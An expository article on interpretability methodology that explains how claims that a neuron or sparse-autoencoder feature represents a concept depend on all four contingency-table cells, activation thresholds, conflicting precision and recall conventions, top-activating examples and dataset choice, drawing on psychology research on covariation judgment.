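# Neglected contingency-table cells in claims that a model feature represents a concept

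## The claim and the four cells that test it

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by examining what happens inside it. Many of their findings are claims that a part of the network represents a particular concept. For example, researchers have reported features for Arabic script, the Golden Gate Bridge, and errors in computer code. The usual evidence is that the part is active when the concept is present. The strength of that evidence also depends on how often the part is active without the concept, and how often the concept appears while the part is inactive. These counts can be recorded in a contingency table, a grid that sorts cases by two properties at once. The table for one part and one concept has four cells, and researchers often fill in only one or two.

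### Units and labels

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. As a token passes through the model's layers, the model turns it into long lists of numbers called activations. For each token, a neuron supplies one number in such a list. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses "neuron" to mean a single unit in the intermediate layer of an MLP, the block that processes each token separately.

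Neurons are hard to name, because many of them respond to several things. In a small language model, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found one that responds to a mix of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They turned to a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

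x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

Here x is the list of activations on one token, b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction, and each f(x) is the amount of that direction in the sum. An SAE feature is a direction together with its amount. The autoencoder sets negative amounts to zero, and its training penalises large totals, so nearly all features are exactly zero on any given token. Bricken and colleagues extracted 4,096 features from 512 neurons in their main example. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which the AI company Anthropic first published in 2024, extracted up to 34 million features from the model Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 of them were active on an average token.

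A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher fits to activations. The fitting procedure uses examples with and without the concept to choose weights w and a constant b so that w·x + b is high for activations x where the concept is present.

Neurons have recently come back into favour. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also take advantage of the fact that neurons are already in the model, whereas an SAE needs a trained dictionary and a probe needs labelled examples. The choice between neurons, SAEs and probes hardly matters for the four cells. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, call them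 all units, and a unit can be any function that gives one number per input.

A unit's label is the text that describes what the unit is supposed to respond to. Papers also call it an explanation or a description. People once wrote most labels by hand, but language models now write them in bulk. For example, GPT-4o mini wrote the label "characters and symbols in Arabic text" for one feature of Google's Gemma 2 model on Neuronpedia, a public site with a page for each feature. Other machine-written labels are as short as "days of the week" or as particular as "years, specifically four-digit years".

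### What the claim predicts

"Represents" can mean several things. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, an ICML 2026 machine-learning paper, lists five criteria that researchers use when they say a unit carries a single meaning: it fires on a coherent set of inputs, it reliably detects a concept, a short description fits its behaviour, it plays one causal role, or nobody can usefully split it further. The paper argues that a unit can meet one criterion without meeting the others, and that reliable detection is not enough to show that a unit carries a single meaning. A contingency table tests detection but doesn't show what the network does with the unit's output.

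For detection, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, interpret a label strictly, as the claim that a neuron is active on all and only the inputs that the label picks out. "All" and "only" are separate predictions. In their example of a neuron labelled "years between 2000 and 2003", "all" fails if the neuron stays inactive on "2001", and "only" fails if it fires on "pizza". Both failures happen in practice. A neuron that GPT-4 had labelled "days of the week" fired on a Wednesday in one test sentence, stayed inactive on a Thursday in another, and fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

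A real unit probably won't pass the strict version on every input, so researchers have to count how often it fails in each way. Suppose a researcher runs a model over 1,000,000 tokens of text. The concept is present on 1,000 tokens, the unit is active on 2,000, and both are true of 900. The other three cells follow by subtraction.

| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unit active** | A = 900 (hits) | B = 1,100 (false activations) | 2,000 |
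| **Unit inactive** | C = 100 (misses) | D = 997,900 (joint absences) | 998,000 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

If the unit were unrelated to the concept, about 2 of its 2,000 activations would fall on concept tokens by chance (2,000 × 1,000 / 1,000,000). In fact, 900 do, so the association is very strong, even though the unit has more false activations (1,100) than hits.

### Deciding what counts as active and as present

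Activations are numbers and concepts have blurred edges, so nobody can fill in the table without two rules. Papers differ on both.

The simplest rule, used by Huang and colleagues, counts any value above zero as "active". Oikarinen and colleagues instead count the inputs in the top fraction of activations, such as the top 5%, and usually choose the fraction that works best on a small held-out set of units. Neuron outputs can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and Tigges and colleagues found that neurons exert most of their influence at the two extremes, above the 97th percentile and below the 3rd. A rule that looks only for high positive values would count the low extreme as inactive.

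To decide whether a concept is "present", a researcher needs a source of truth about the text. Bricken and colleagues could write a formula for Arabic script because its characters occupy known blocks of the Unicode standard, but most concepts have no such formula. *Scaling Monosemanticity* used another model, Claude 3 Opus, to grade how well a label fits the activating text, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). To fill the four cells from these grades, a researcher must decide whether a 2, "only loosely related", counts as present. Oikarinen and colleagues use human raters and count the concept as present when at least half of them see it. Even plain labels can be ambiguous. Huang and colleagues had to decide whether "between 2000 and 2003" includes 2000 and 2003, and they decided that it does.

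The counts also depend on whether each case is a token or a character. The model that Bricken and colleagues studied often splits one Arabic character into two tokens, and their Arabic feature typically fires only on the second. Counting by token then records a miss for each such character, which counting by character would not.

Changing the threshold for "active" moves cases between rows. In the million-token example, if the researcher raises the threshold until only the 1,000 strongest activations count, and 700 of those are hits, then 200 former hits become misses and 800 former false activations become joint absences. The counts are now A = 700, B = 300, C = 300 and D = 998,700, although the network and the text are the same. Loosening the rule for "present" moves cases between columns. If the label widens from "the Golden Gate Bridge" to "San Francisco landmarks", some false activations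 become hits and some joint absences become misses.

The threshold has a large effect in real features. In the work of Bricken and colleagues, Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which their Arabic-script feature is active at all. That share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where its activation exceeds 5. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that essentially all of the strongest activations are references to the bridge, while weaker ones include other tourist attractions and similar bridges. A critical 2024 commentary, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, estimates by eye from a published graph that the name fits fewer than 10% of the feature's activations.

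There is a decent case for a high threshold, because strong activations generally affect the model's output more. When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in one model, its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. But with a high threshold, the claim is only that the unit detects the concept when strongly active, and occurrences of the concept that activate it weakly count as misses. The commentary makes this point about a feature for errors in code. Someone who shut a system down whenever that feature fired would get too many false alarms at a low threshold and miss real errors at a high one.

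### Seven scores from one table

Researchers rarely report the four counts. They report a score instead, and each score leaves out part of the table. These are the common scores for the million tokens, at the original threshold and at the higher one.

| Score | Formula | Any activation | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature precision | A/(A+B) | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Feature recall | A/(A+C) | 0.90 | 0.70 |
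| False positive rate | B/(B+D) | 0.11% | 0.03% |
| Accuracy | (A+D)/(A+B+C+D) | 99.88% | 99.94% |
| F1 | 2A/(2A+B+C) | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Intersection over union | A/(A+B+C) | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Phi correlation | (AD−BC)/√[(A+B)(C+D)(A+C)(B+D)] | 0.64 | 0.70 |

Feature precision is 900/2,000, so when this unit fires, the concept is present slightly less than half the time. Feature precision does not depend on misses. If the corpus had another 50,000 concept tokens on which the unit stayed inactive, feature precision would still be 0.45, while feature recall would drop from 0.90 to below 0.02. Feature recall, which is 900/1,000 here, does not depend on how often the unit fires without the concept, so a unit that fired on every token in the corpus would score 1.

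The false positive rate is only 1,100/999,000, or 0.11%, because the concept is rare. Concept-free tokens outnumber concept tokens by 999 to 1, so even this rate produces more false activations than hits. Hits and misses don't affect the rate, and a unit that never fires has a false positive rate of zero.

Accuracy uses all four cells but is the least informative score in the table. The unit under study is correct on 900 + 997,900 = 998,800 of a million tokens, or 99.88%, and nearly all of these are tokens where the concept is absent and the unit doesn't fire. A dead unit, which never fires, would be right on the 999,000 tokens without the concept and wrong on the 1,000 with it, giving it a slightly higher accuracy of 99.90%.

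F1, the harmonic mean of feature precision and feature recall, is 1,800/3,000 = 0.60. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the hits by the number of tokens where the unit is active or the concept is present, which gives 900/2,100 = 0.43. Reporting both adds no evidence, because F1 equals 2·IoU/(1 + IoU), and Oikarinen and colleagues show that the two always put labels in the same order. Neither score counts joint absences or distinguishes false activations from misses. Exchanging B and C, which gives the unit 100 false activations and 1,100 misses, leaves F1 at 0.60, even though the unit is now right nine times in ten when it fires and misses more than half of the tokens where the concept is present.

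The phi correlation is the Pearson correlation applied to two yes-or-no variables. Its numerator is 900 × 997,900 − 1,100 × 100 = 898,000,000, and its denominator is the square root of 2,000 × 998,000 × 1,000 × 999,000, or about 1,412,000,000. The result is 0.64. Phi uses all four cells, but when D is much larger than the others, it is very close to the square root of feature precision times feature recall, here √(0.45 × 0.90) ≈ 0.64. In practice, then, joint absences barely change phi, and exchanging B and C does not change it at all. Some of these scores perform much better than others when researchers test them with deliberately wrong labels, but none of them alone shows whether the unit fires too widely or too narrowly, which requires comparing feature precision with feature recall.

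Some units have high feature recall but much lower feature precision. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) identified SAE features associated with grammatical categories such as nouns and verbs, then tested them on new tokens. Recall was mostly 0.95 or higher, so the noun features would have looked excellent if tested only on nouns. But precision was limited, because features chosen for one category also fired on others. Features that respond to the first token of a text, whatever its category, further complicated the results.

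### Twenty perfect examples

The evidence readers most often see for a label is a short list of top-activating examples, the inputs on which the unit's activation is highest. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, for instance, illustrates its features with examples from the top 20 text inputs in a dataset. For the unit in the worked table, all 20 could contain the concept even though feature precision is only 0.45. This requires only that 20 of the 900 hits have higher activations than all 1,100 false activations, which is expected if the unit responds most strongly to central cases of its concept.

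If someone had drawn the twenty examples at random from the 2,000 active tokens, a perfect run would be powerful evidence, because a unit with a feature precision of 0.45 would produce one less than once in eight million tries. A perfect run is not powerful evidence when the examples are chosen by ranking activations, because the twenty are then 1% of the unit's activations, all from one end of the scale.

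The same top examples would also fit a far worse table. If the unit's twenty strongest activations were its only hits, the cells could be A = 20, B = 1,980, C = 980 and D = 997,020. Feature precision would then be 0.01 and feature recall 0.02, but the list of top examples would look just as good. A perfect list of twenty shows that A is at least 20, but it puts no limit on C.

### The same words in opposite directions

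Precision and recall come from the study of classifiers, where a prediction is checked against the truth. With a unit and a label, either can serve as the prediction. One can ask whether the unit's firing predicts the concept, or whether the concept's presence predicts that the unit will fire. Oikarinen and colleagues call these the classification and simulation framings and describe the choice between them as arbitrary. Switching framings leaves hits and joint absences unchanged but swaps false positives with false negatives, and therefore precision with recall. F1, intersection over union, accuracy and phi are the same in both framings.

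Huang and colleagues and Oikarinen and colleagues use the simulation framing. In their work, "recall" is the share of activations that the label accounts for, A/(A+B), and "precision" is the share of concept cases on which the unit fires, A/(A+C). The research group EleutherAI also treats the label as the classifier. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic data, instead scores each SAE feature as a detector of a known concept. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) also scores features as detectors, but against human annotations.

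Huang and colleagues report a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50 for GPT-4's labels on neurons of the older model GPT-2 XL. This means that the neurons fired on 64% of the concept cases in the test, and that half of the tested activations fitted the label. A reader used to the detector framing would wrongly conclude that the neurons are right 64% of the time when they fire, and that they fire on half of the concept cases.

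In medicine and statistics, "specificity" is the share of concept-free cases that correctly test negative, D/(B+D), or one minus the false positive rate. Bricken and colleagues and *Scaling Monosemanticity* instead use it for how reliably the context is present when the feature is on, which is the feature's precision. The unit in the worked table has a specificity of 99.89% in the statistical sense and 45% in the interpretability sense. "Sensitivity" is less ambiguous because both fields use it to mean roughly A/(A+C).

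"Feature precision" and "feature recall" always mean precision and recall with the unit as the detector. Figures from papers that use the terms the other way around are converted to match.

| Where | Word used | Cells | Equivalent | Worked table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues; Oikarinen and colleagues; EleutherAI | recall | A/(A+B) | feature precision | 0.45 |
| The same three | precision | A/(A+C) | feature recall | 0.90 |
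| Huang and colleagues | Type I error | C | miss | 100 |
| Huang and colleagues | Type II error | B | false activation | 1,100 |
| *SynthSAEBench*; *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* | precision | A/(A+B) | feature precision | 0.45 |
| The same two | recall | A/(A+C) | feature recall | 0.90 |
| Bricken and colleagues; *Scaling Monosemanticity* | specificity | A/(A+B) | feature precision | 0.45 |
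| Statistics textbooks | specificity | D/(B+D) | 1 − false positive rate | 99.89% |

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) defines sensitivity as how reliably a feature activates on texts similar to its activating examples. A language model writes these texts directly from the examples, without an intermediate label. Sensitivity is close to feature recall but not equivalent to it, because the "concept" is whatever the activating examples share, which may be narrower than any label someone has given the feature.

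## When co-occurrence is good evidence and when it is not

When two things are both rare, a single hit is strong evidence that they are connected, but only against the hypothesis that they are unconnected. A researcher choosing a label for a feature usually has other alternatives to consider. Psychologists studied how people neglect cells when judging whether two things are related decades before anyone labelled a feature in a language model. For a long time, most of them treated a preference for hits as a plain error, but the argument from rarity, which came later, partly defends it.

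### How people judge whether two things are related

In 1963 the psychologist Jan Smedslund published two experiments on nurses. As Beyth-Marom (1982) describes the task in *Perception of correlation reexamined*, each nurse looked once through 100 cards, each with one letter for a symptom and one for a diagnosis, and judged whether symptom A was useful for diagnosing F. *"The Concept of Correlation in Adults" Comes of Age* (2020) reports that nearly all of them saw a connection, even though the symptom was equally common with and without the disease. Smedslund concluded that adults without statistical training, if they reason statistically at all, tend to rely only on the number of cases where both things are present.

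Smedslund's conclusion is probably too strong. Beyth-Marom objects that the instructions directed the nurses' attention to the hits by telling them to concentrate entirely on A and F. Other experimenters who drew attention to hits and joint absences found that people used both. Vallée-Tourangeau, Hollingsworth and Murphy (1998), in *'Attentional Bias' in correlation judgments?*, argue that Smedslund's own data don't support the conclusion either. In their replication of the main experiment, participants clearly distinguished sets of cases that had the same number of hits but different correlations. But participants still showed some bias. They overestimated the number of hits in two of the five sets, and when the true correlation was zero, their judgements depended on how common the disease was.

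*Judgment of Contingency Between Responses and Outcomes* (Jenkins and Ward, 1965) reports a different kind of neglect. People pressed one of two buttons on each of 60 trials and saw either "score" or "no score", then rated their control over the outcome from 0 to 100. Jenkins and Ward measured actual control as ΔP, the probability of a score after one button minus its probability after the other. In one problem, a score appeared 80% of the time whichever button people pressed, so ΔP was zero, but the median rating was 72.5. In another, one button produced a score 80% of the time and the other 20%, so ΔP was 0.6, but the median rating was only 55.

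Across the whole experiment, ratings had a correlation of 0.70 with the number of successes. With successes held constant, their correlation with the actual contingency averaged 0.13, which was not significantly different from zero. Bad memory doesn't explain this, because people in a later questionnaire saw the counts already sorted into four cells and still gave a median rating of 77 to a problem with no control and 48 successes, and 50 to a problem with a ΔP of 0.7 and 40 successes. Since a success could follow either button, these people were using more than one cell but failing to compare one row of the table with the other.

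Later experiments estimated how much each cell contributes to people's judgements. In *Assessment of an Information Integration Account of Contingency Judgment*, Kao and Wasserman (1993) used problems in which the two events were unrelated. In the terms used for a unit and a concept, hits had the most influence, joint absences had the least, and false activations and misses were in between. The cells' influence was more uneven when people saw cases one at a time than when they saw a summary table. In *Contributions of specific cell information to judgments of interevent contingency*, Wasserman, Dorner and Kao (1990) had earlier found the same order in judgements about a drug and a skin rash, even among students who said that the four cells were equally important. In *Multiple Methods for Examining Biased Information Use in Contingency Judgments*, Levin, Wasserman and Kao (1993) found that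 people gave hits more weight when they expected a positive relation than when they expected a negative one.

Beyth-Marom's experiment suggests that the wording of interpretability claims may encourage the error. She asked 273 volunteers what "a strong relationship" between two variables meant and offered five interpretations. About a third chose a narrow reading that ignored at least half of the table when the variables were a symptom and a disease, each either present or absent, but fewer than 6% did when they were an animal's skin colour (light or dark) and the temperature (high or low). Only about one person in eight chose the correct reading in either case. Describing a feature as "active or inactive" and a concept as "present or absent" resembles the symptom and disease case, because one value is an event and the other is its absence.

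### Testing only where the answer should be "yes"

People can also neglect a cell by never collecting the cases that belong in it. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argue that many supposed examples of confirmation bias are better understood as a positive test strategy. People using this strategy test cases they expect to have the property of interest and seldom test cases they expect to lack it. They may be willing to accept evidence against their hypothesis, but they look for it in only some of the cases that could provide it.

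The essay *Positive Bias* illustrates the problem with a task in which people try to discover a rule about triplets of numbers by proposing triplets and hearing whether each one fits. Someone who suspects that the numbers must increase by two proposes 8-10-12, hears that it fits, and announces that rule. The actual rule is that the numbers must be in ascending order. Every triplet that increases by two fits the actual rule too, so proposing more of them cannot reveal the mistake. Proposing 20-23-26 would reveal it, because that triplet fits but does not increase by two.

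A researcher who thinks that a unit represents the Golden Gate Bridge might test it only on sentences about the bridge. These tests would show that the label is too broad if the unit failed to fire on half of the sentences, but they could not show that the unit also fires on Alcatraz. A researcher who instead checks only the inputs that activate the unit can find such false activations, but not the bridge sentences that the unit misses.

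### Why a hit can be worth more than a joint absence

The argument for attending to hits depends on treating the question as one of inference. In *A Bayesian view of covariation assessment*, McKenzie and Mikkelsen (2007) distinguish between describing how strong a relation is in a given table and judging how likely it is that any relation exists. For the second question, the weight of a case is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of observing it if the two things are related divided by the probability if they are not. By Bayes' theorem, observing the case multiplies the odds that they are related by this ratio.

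In McKenzie and Mikkelsen's example, two properties each occur in 10% of cases, and they either have a correlation of 0.5 or are independent. If they are independent, the probability that both are present is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If they are correlated, it is 0.055, so observing both has a likelihood ratio of 5.5 in favor of the correlation. The probability that both are absent rises only from 0.81 to 0.855, a ratio of 1.06.

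The contrast is far greater at rates more typical of sparse-autoencoder features. Suppose a concept is present on one token in a thousand and a unit is active equally often. If they are strongly linked, with feature precision and feature recall both 0.9, 0.0009 of tokens are hits, 0.0001 are false activations, 0.0001 are misses and 0.9989 are joint absences. If they are independent, only 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001 of tokens are hits. Here are the likelihood ratios for one randomly sampled token, next to those from McKenzie and Mikkelsen's example.

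| Case | Rates of 0.1, correlation 0.5 | Rates of 0.001, precision and recall 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Hit | 5.5 | 900 |
| False activation | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Miss | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Joint absence | 1.06 | 1.0009 |

One hit multiplies the odds of the link by 900, and a false activation or a miss divides them by about 10. Roughly 7,600 joint absences would match a single hit, so it is reasonable here to ignore joint absences and pay most attention to hits.

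McKenzie and Mikkelsen prove that a hit is more informative than a joint absence whenever the two rates add up to less than 1, provided that the rates are the same under both hypotheses. If people judge evidence this way, they should prefer joint absences when absence is rare. In an experiment with 160 students, some were told that a genotype and a personality trait were each present in 5 people out of 50, and others were told that each was present in 45. The students chose which was better evidence of a relation, a person with both or a person with neither. In the first group, 16% chose the person with neither, compared with 39% in the second.

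That result was a shift, but a second experiment, with 306 students, produced a reversal by using a familiar subject. The students knew that few pupils are emotionally disturbed and few drop out of school. When the records listed whether a pupil was emotionally healthy and had graduated, most students thought that a "no" on both was better evidence than a "yes" on both. With unfamiliar genotypes and personality types, they mostly chose whichever case had two yeses. McKenzie and Mikkelsen attribute this preference to a default assumption that presence is rare, which is usually true outside the laboratory. Jenkins and Ward had suggested something similar about their own results. Lights do not often come on until somebody presses a switch, so a person who presses one and sees a light has good reason to infer control. The inference fails in an experiment where the light comes on 80% of the time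 whether or not anyone presses the switch.

The defence of relying on co-occurrence is weaker for probes than for sparse features, because researchers often train and test probes on sets in which half the examples contain the concept. If the probe also answers "present" half the time, with precision and recall of 0.9, a joint presence and a joint absence each multiply the odds of a link by only 0.45/0.25 = 1.8.

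A factor of 900 may not be enough when a researcher has searched through many units. Suppose one feature in a dictionary of 4,096 has the strong link to the concept, and each of the others is unrelated to it but fires on one token in a thousand. About four unrelated features will fire on any concept token by chance. If a feature fires there, the odds that it is the linked one rise from 1:4,095 to about 1:4.5. A second hit, on an unrelated piece of text, raises them to about 200:1. A handful of independent hits is therefore enough to rule out chance, even after a large search.

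### Hits do not separate rival labels

Chance is seldom a serious alternative explanation for the co-occurrence of a unit's activation and a concept. Researchers usually write a label after reading text that activates the unit, so the label probably has some connection to the unit's behaviour. They are more likely to be wrong about how much of the concept the unit covers, how broad the label should be, or which of several properties that occur together the unit responds to.

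The simplest example of something co-occurrence can't show is coverage, the share of a concept's occurrences on which a unit fires. Suppose two units both have a precision of 0.9 for a concept found on one token in a thousand, but one fires on nine tenths of the concept's occurrences and the other on only a tenth. Twenty independent hits, meaning activations where the concept is present, would multiply the odds that a unit has this precision rather than firing at random by about 10⁵⁹. But they would not help a researcher tell which of the two units it is. A randomly drawn activation has a 0.9 probability of being a hit for either unit, so the likelihood ratio between them is 0.9/0.9 = 1, however many hits the researcher draws.

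Sampling from the concept's occurrences settles that question quickly. Each hit now favours the wide unit by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each miss favours the narrow one by the same factor. If the unit fires on nine concept tokens out of ten, the odds in favour of wide coverage rise by a factor of 9⁸, or about 43 million. There is also an indirect route, because

feature recall = feature precision × (activation rate / base rate).

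The wide unit is active on 0.1% of tokens and the narrow one on about 0.011%, so their recalls are 0.9 and 0.1. A researcher can easily measure how often a unit fires, but the formula also requires the concept's base rate, which can't be calculated from activations alone.

The choice of sample matters in the opposite direction when the alternative label is broader. Suppose a unit for the Golden Gate Bridge fires on 90% of references to the bridge, a unit for San Francisco landmarks fires on 90% of references to any of them, and each fires on one token in a thousand elsewhere. If the researcher tests only sentences about the bridge, a hit has a probability of 0.9 under either label, so again no number of hits can distinguish the two. The researcher can distinguish them by testing a sentence about Alcatraz. If the unit fires on the reference to Alcatraz, the odds of the broader label against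 the narrower one rise by a factor of 0.9/0.001 = 900.

A random sample of activations would help here too, because a unit for landmarks in general would often fire on text that doesn't mention the bridge. Only these false activations would show that the bridge label is too narrow. The hits can't count against the broader label, since every reference to the bridge is also a reference to a San Francisco landmark. For the same reason, widening a label can never lower its feature precision, and the label "text" would have a precision of 1 for every unit in a language model.

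Even a complete table can fail to distinguish confounded concepts. Suppose all the French text in a dataset comes from parliamentary debates, and all the parliamentary debates are in French. A unit that responds to French would then produce the same four counts as a unit that responds to parliamentary language. The likelihood ratio between the two explanations would be 1 for hits, misses, false activations and joint absences.

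A few exceptions in the data help little unless the researcher looks for them. Suppose that 2% of the French text is not parliamentary, and that a French unit and a parliamentary unit each fire on 90% of the text they respond to and on one in a thousand other texts. On a randomly chosen piece of French, the French unit fires with probability 0.9 and the parliamentary unit with probability 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.001 ≈ 0.882. Each hit therefore multiplies the odds that the unit responds to French rather than parliamentary text by only 1.02, and it would take about 150 hits to raise even odds to 20 to 1. If the researcher instead picks out a French recipe and the unit fires on it, that hit multiplies the odds by 900.

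## Top-activating examples and what they leave out

Researchers usually label a unit from its top-activating examples. They run the model over a dataset, record the unit's activation on each input, sort the inputs by activation, read the top ten or twenty, and write down what these have in common. A language model may do the reading and writing, but it is often given top-activating examples too. Researchers seldom look for an input like the French recipe, which would distinguish between two explanations.

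A list of top-activating examples estimates the probability that the concept is present when the activation is among the highest in that dataset. Even if every example on the list contains the concept, feature precision and feature recall can be very low. A larger dataset makes the list even less typical of what the unit does, because the top twenty tokens are 0.002% of a million tokens but only 0.000002% of a billion. The examples are also biased toward fitting the label, because whoever writes the label picks it to fit the same inputs that later illustrate it.

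### One neuron, three labels

The best-known demonstration of the problem is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), a study of a language model from 2018. The researchers treated each of the 768 numbers that BERT's final layer produces for a sentence as a neuron. They ran the model on 624,712 sentences from four corpora: 164,246 questions from Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 passages from Wikipedia at large, and 198,085 sentences from online novels.

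On the Quora questions, neuron 221 responded most strongly to questions about what a song means, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. On the question-answering passages, its top sentences opened with a date and reported an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. In the novels, its top sentences described somebody taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher with only one of these corpora could have labelled the neuron "song titles" or "historical events" and supported the label with a convincing list of examples.

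To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top ten sentences for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction (a randomly weighted mixture of all 768 numbers), or ten sentences drawn at random. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which corpus it came from but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random.

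| Source of the ten sentences | Number annotated | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did | Sentences fitting the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 20 (80%) | 2 (8%) | 3 (12%) | 6.80 |
| Random directions | 33 | 27 (82%) | 6 (18%) | 0 | 6.89 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 11 (38%) | 14 (48%) | 5.05 |

Top-activating sentences clearly have more in common than random ones, but a random direction produces lists that are just as coherent as a neuron's. The patterns also changed with the corpus, with each neuron showing about 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. Within a list, the average pattern fitted only about seven of the ten top-activating sentences. Annotators probably read some of the patterns into the sentences, since at least one of them saw a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets. Annotators' averages ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns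 per direction.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion mainly by geometry. If each sentence's 768 numbers are the coordinates of a point, sentences with similar meanings lie close together, and each corpus mostly occupies its own region. A linear classifier could tell with high accuracy which corpus a sentence came from. The top ten sentences for any direction are those furthest out along it. Within one corpus these tend to be neighbours, so they resemble each other whether or not the direction itself has a meaning. Another corpus has different sentences at its outer edge. The researchers tested this explanation by scoring how closely the distances among a direction's top sentences matched the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The score averaged 0.026 where annotators had seen a pattern and 0.010 where they had not, with a p-value of 0.0004.

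A few odd sentences also appear in many neurons' lists. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons, and the most outlying 1% of Quora questions filled 48% of top-ten places. But the illusion persisted after the researchers removed the most outlying 1%, and even 10%, so outliers can't fully explain it.

Oikarinen and colleagues see another cause in looking only at high activations. The BERT study has some evidence for this view. Its researchers sorted each corpus into fifths across the full range of a neuron's activation and counted how often common words appeared in each fifth. In a single corpus, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily from the lowest fifth to the highest for between 23% and 30% of the neuron–word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed this pattern in all four corpora, but chance would produce practically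 none. Some of these neurons therefore do track something that holds across corpora, although a list of ten sentences may not reveal it.

A top-ten list is especially misleading if a neuron responds to several concepts at different strengths. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2026) found that, in several language models, even neurons highly salient for one concept also responded to others, and each concept's activations tended to cluster in their own range, with little overlap. A top-ten list for such a neuron would show only the concept with the highest range.

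### When the labelled dataset changes

A label chosen by a score still depends on the dataset, as does one chosen by eye. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues studied a network that classifies images by scene. They used NetDissect, which labels a neuron with the concept that best matches its high activations in a set of annotated images. They labelled the same 123 neurons twice, once with 19,733 images from the ADE20k dataset and once with 10,103 from the Pascal dataset, and 60 of the neurons received very different labels.

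Neuron 239, for instance, was labeled "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal. Neuron 257 went from "tent" to "bus". Other changes were harmless, such as "plant" becoming "potted plant", or understandable, such as "runway" becoming "airplane". For neurons with two very different labels, the second label usually scored below 0.04, NetDissect's threshold for a match, when tested on the first dataset. This suggests that most of these neurons don't simply respond to both concepts.

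Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the datasets' different contents are responsible. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. A difference that large can greatly change a neuron's apparent precision even if the neuron stays the same. Suppose a neuron fires on half of all dog images and 1% of other images. In 10,000 images with Pascal's base rate, it would fire on 600 dog images and 88 others, for a feature precision of 0.87. With ADE20k's base rate, it would fire on about 25 dog images and 100 others, for a precision of 0.20. Researchers might label the neuron "dog" based on the Pascal counts but look for another label based on the ADE20k counts, although feature recall is 0.5 in both cases.

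A label can also change for reasons other than base rates, such as when one dataset lacks the right word or shows a concept in unusual settings. Whatever the cause, the claim "this neuron represents dogs" is incomplete without the name of the dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using a dataset that resembles the network's training data, while Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several.

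### Sampling every level of activation

The bias from reading only top-activating examples is easier to correct than the bias from the dataset, because a researcher can also read examples from the rest of the activation range. Bricken and colleagues did this because they thought their own earlier work had relied too much on top examples. Many neurons that respond to several unrelated things seem to respond to only one until someone reads the examples that activate them more weakly.

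*Towards Monosemanticity* divided the range between zero and each unit's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from each. One of its authors, without knowing which units were SAE features and which were neurons, formed a hypothesis about each unit and scored how well each interval fitted it. Across 412 intervals from 162 units, the median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A score above 8 counted as quite interpretable, and 0 meant that the annotator could not form a hypothesis. The advantage of features over neurons therefore did not depend on showing only the top-activating examples. Within a feature, though, the stronger intervals fitted the hypothesis better than the weaker ones.

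Equal intervals still overrepresent strong activations. The 2,000 activations of the unit in the worked table might divide into five intervals as follows.

| Activation, as a share of the maximum | Activations | Hits | Precision in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100% | 40 | 40 | 1.00 |
| 60–80% | 100 | 95 | 0.95 |
| 40–60% | 260 | 221 | 0.85 |
| 20–40% | 600 | 344 | 0.57 |
| 0–20% | 1,000 | 200 | 0.20 |
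| **All** | **2,000** | **900** | **0.45** |

A reader who checked ten examples from each band would find that the label fitted about 71% of them, because the 40 strongest activations would count as much as the 1,000 weakest. To recover feature precision, the reader must multiply each band's precision by its share of the activations and add the results, which gives 0.45. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's public feature pages, which show examples from evenly spaced intervals. It asks Anthropic to print the share of activations beside each interval, and notes that the median activation of the Golden Gate Bridge feature falls where Claude itself graded the text as irrelevant to the bridge.

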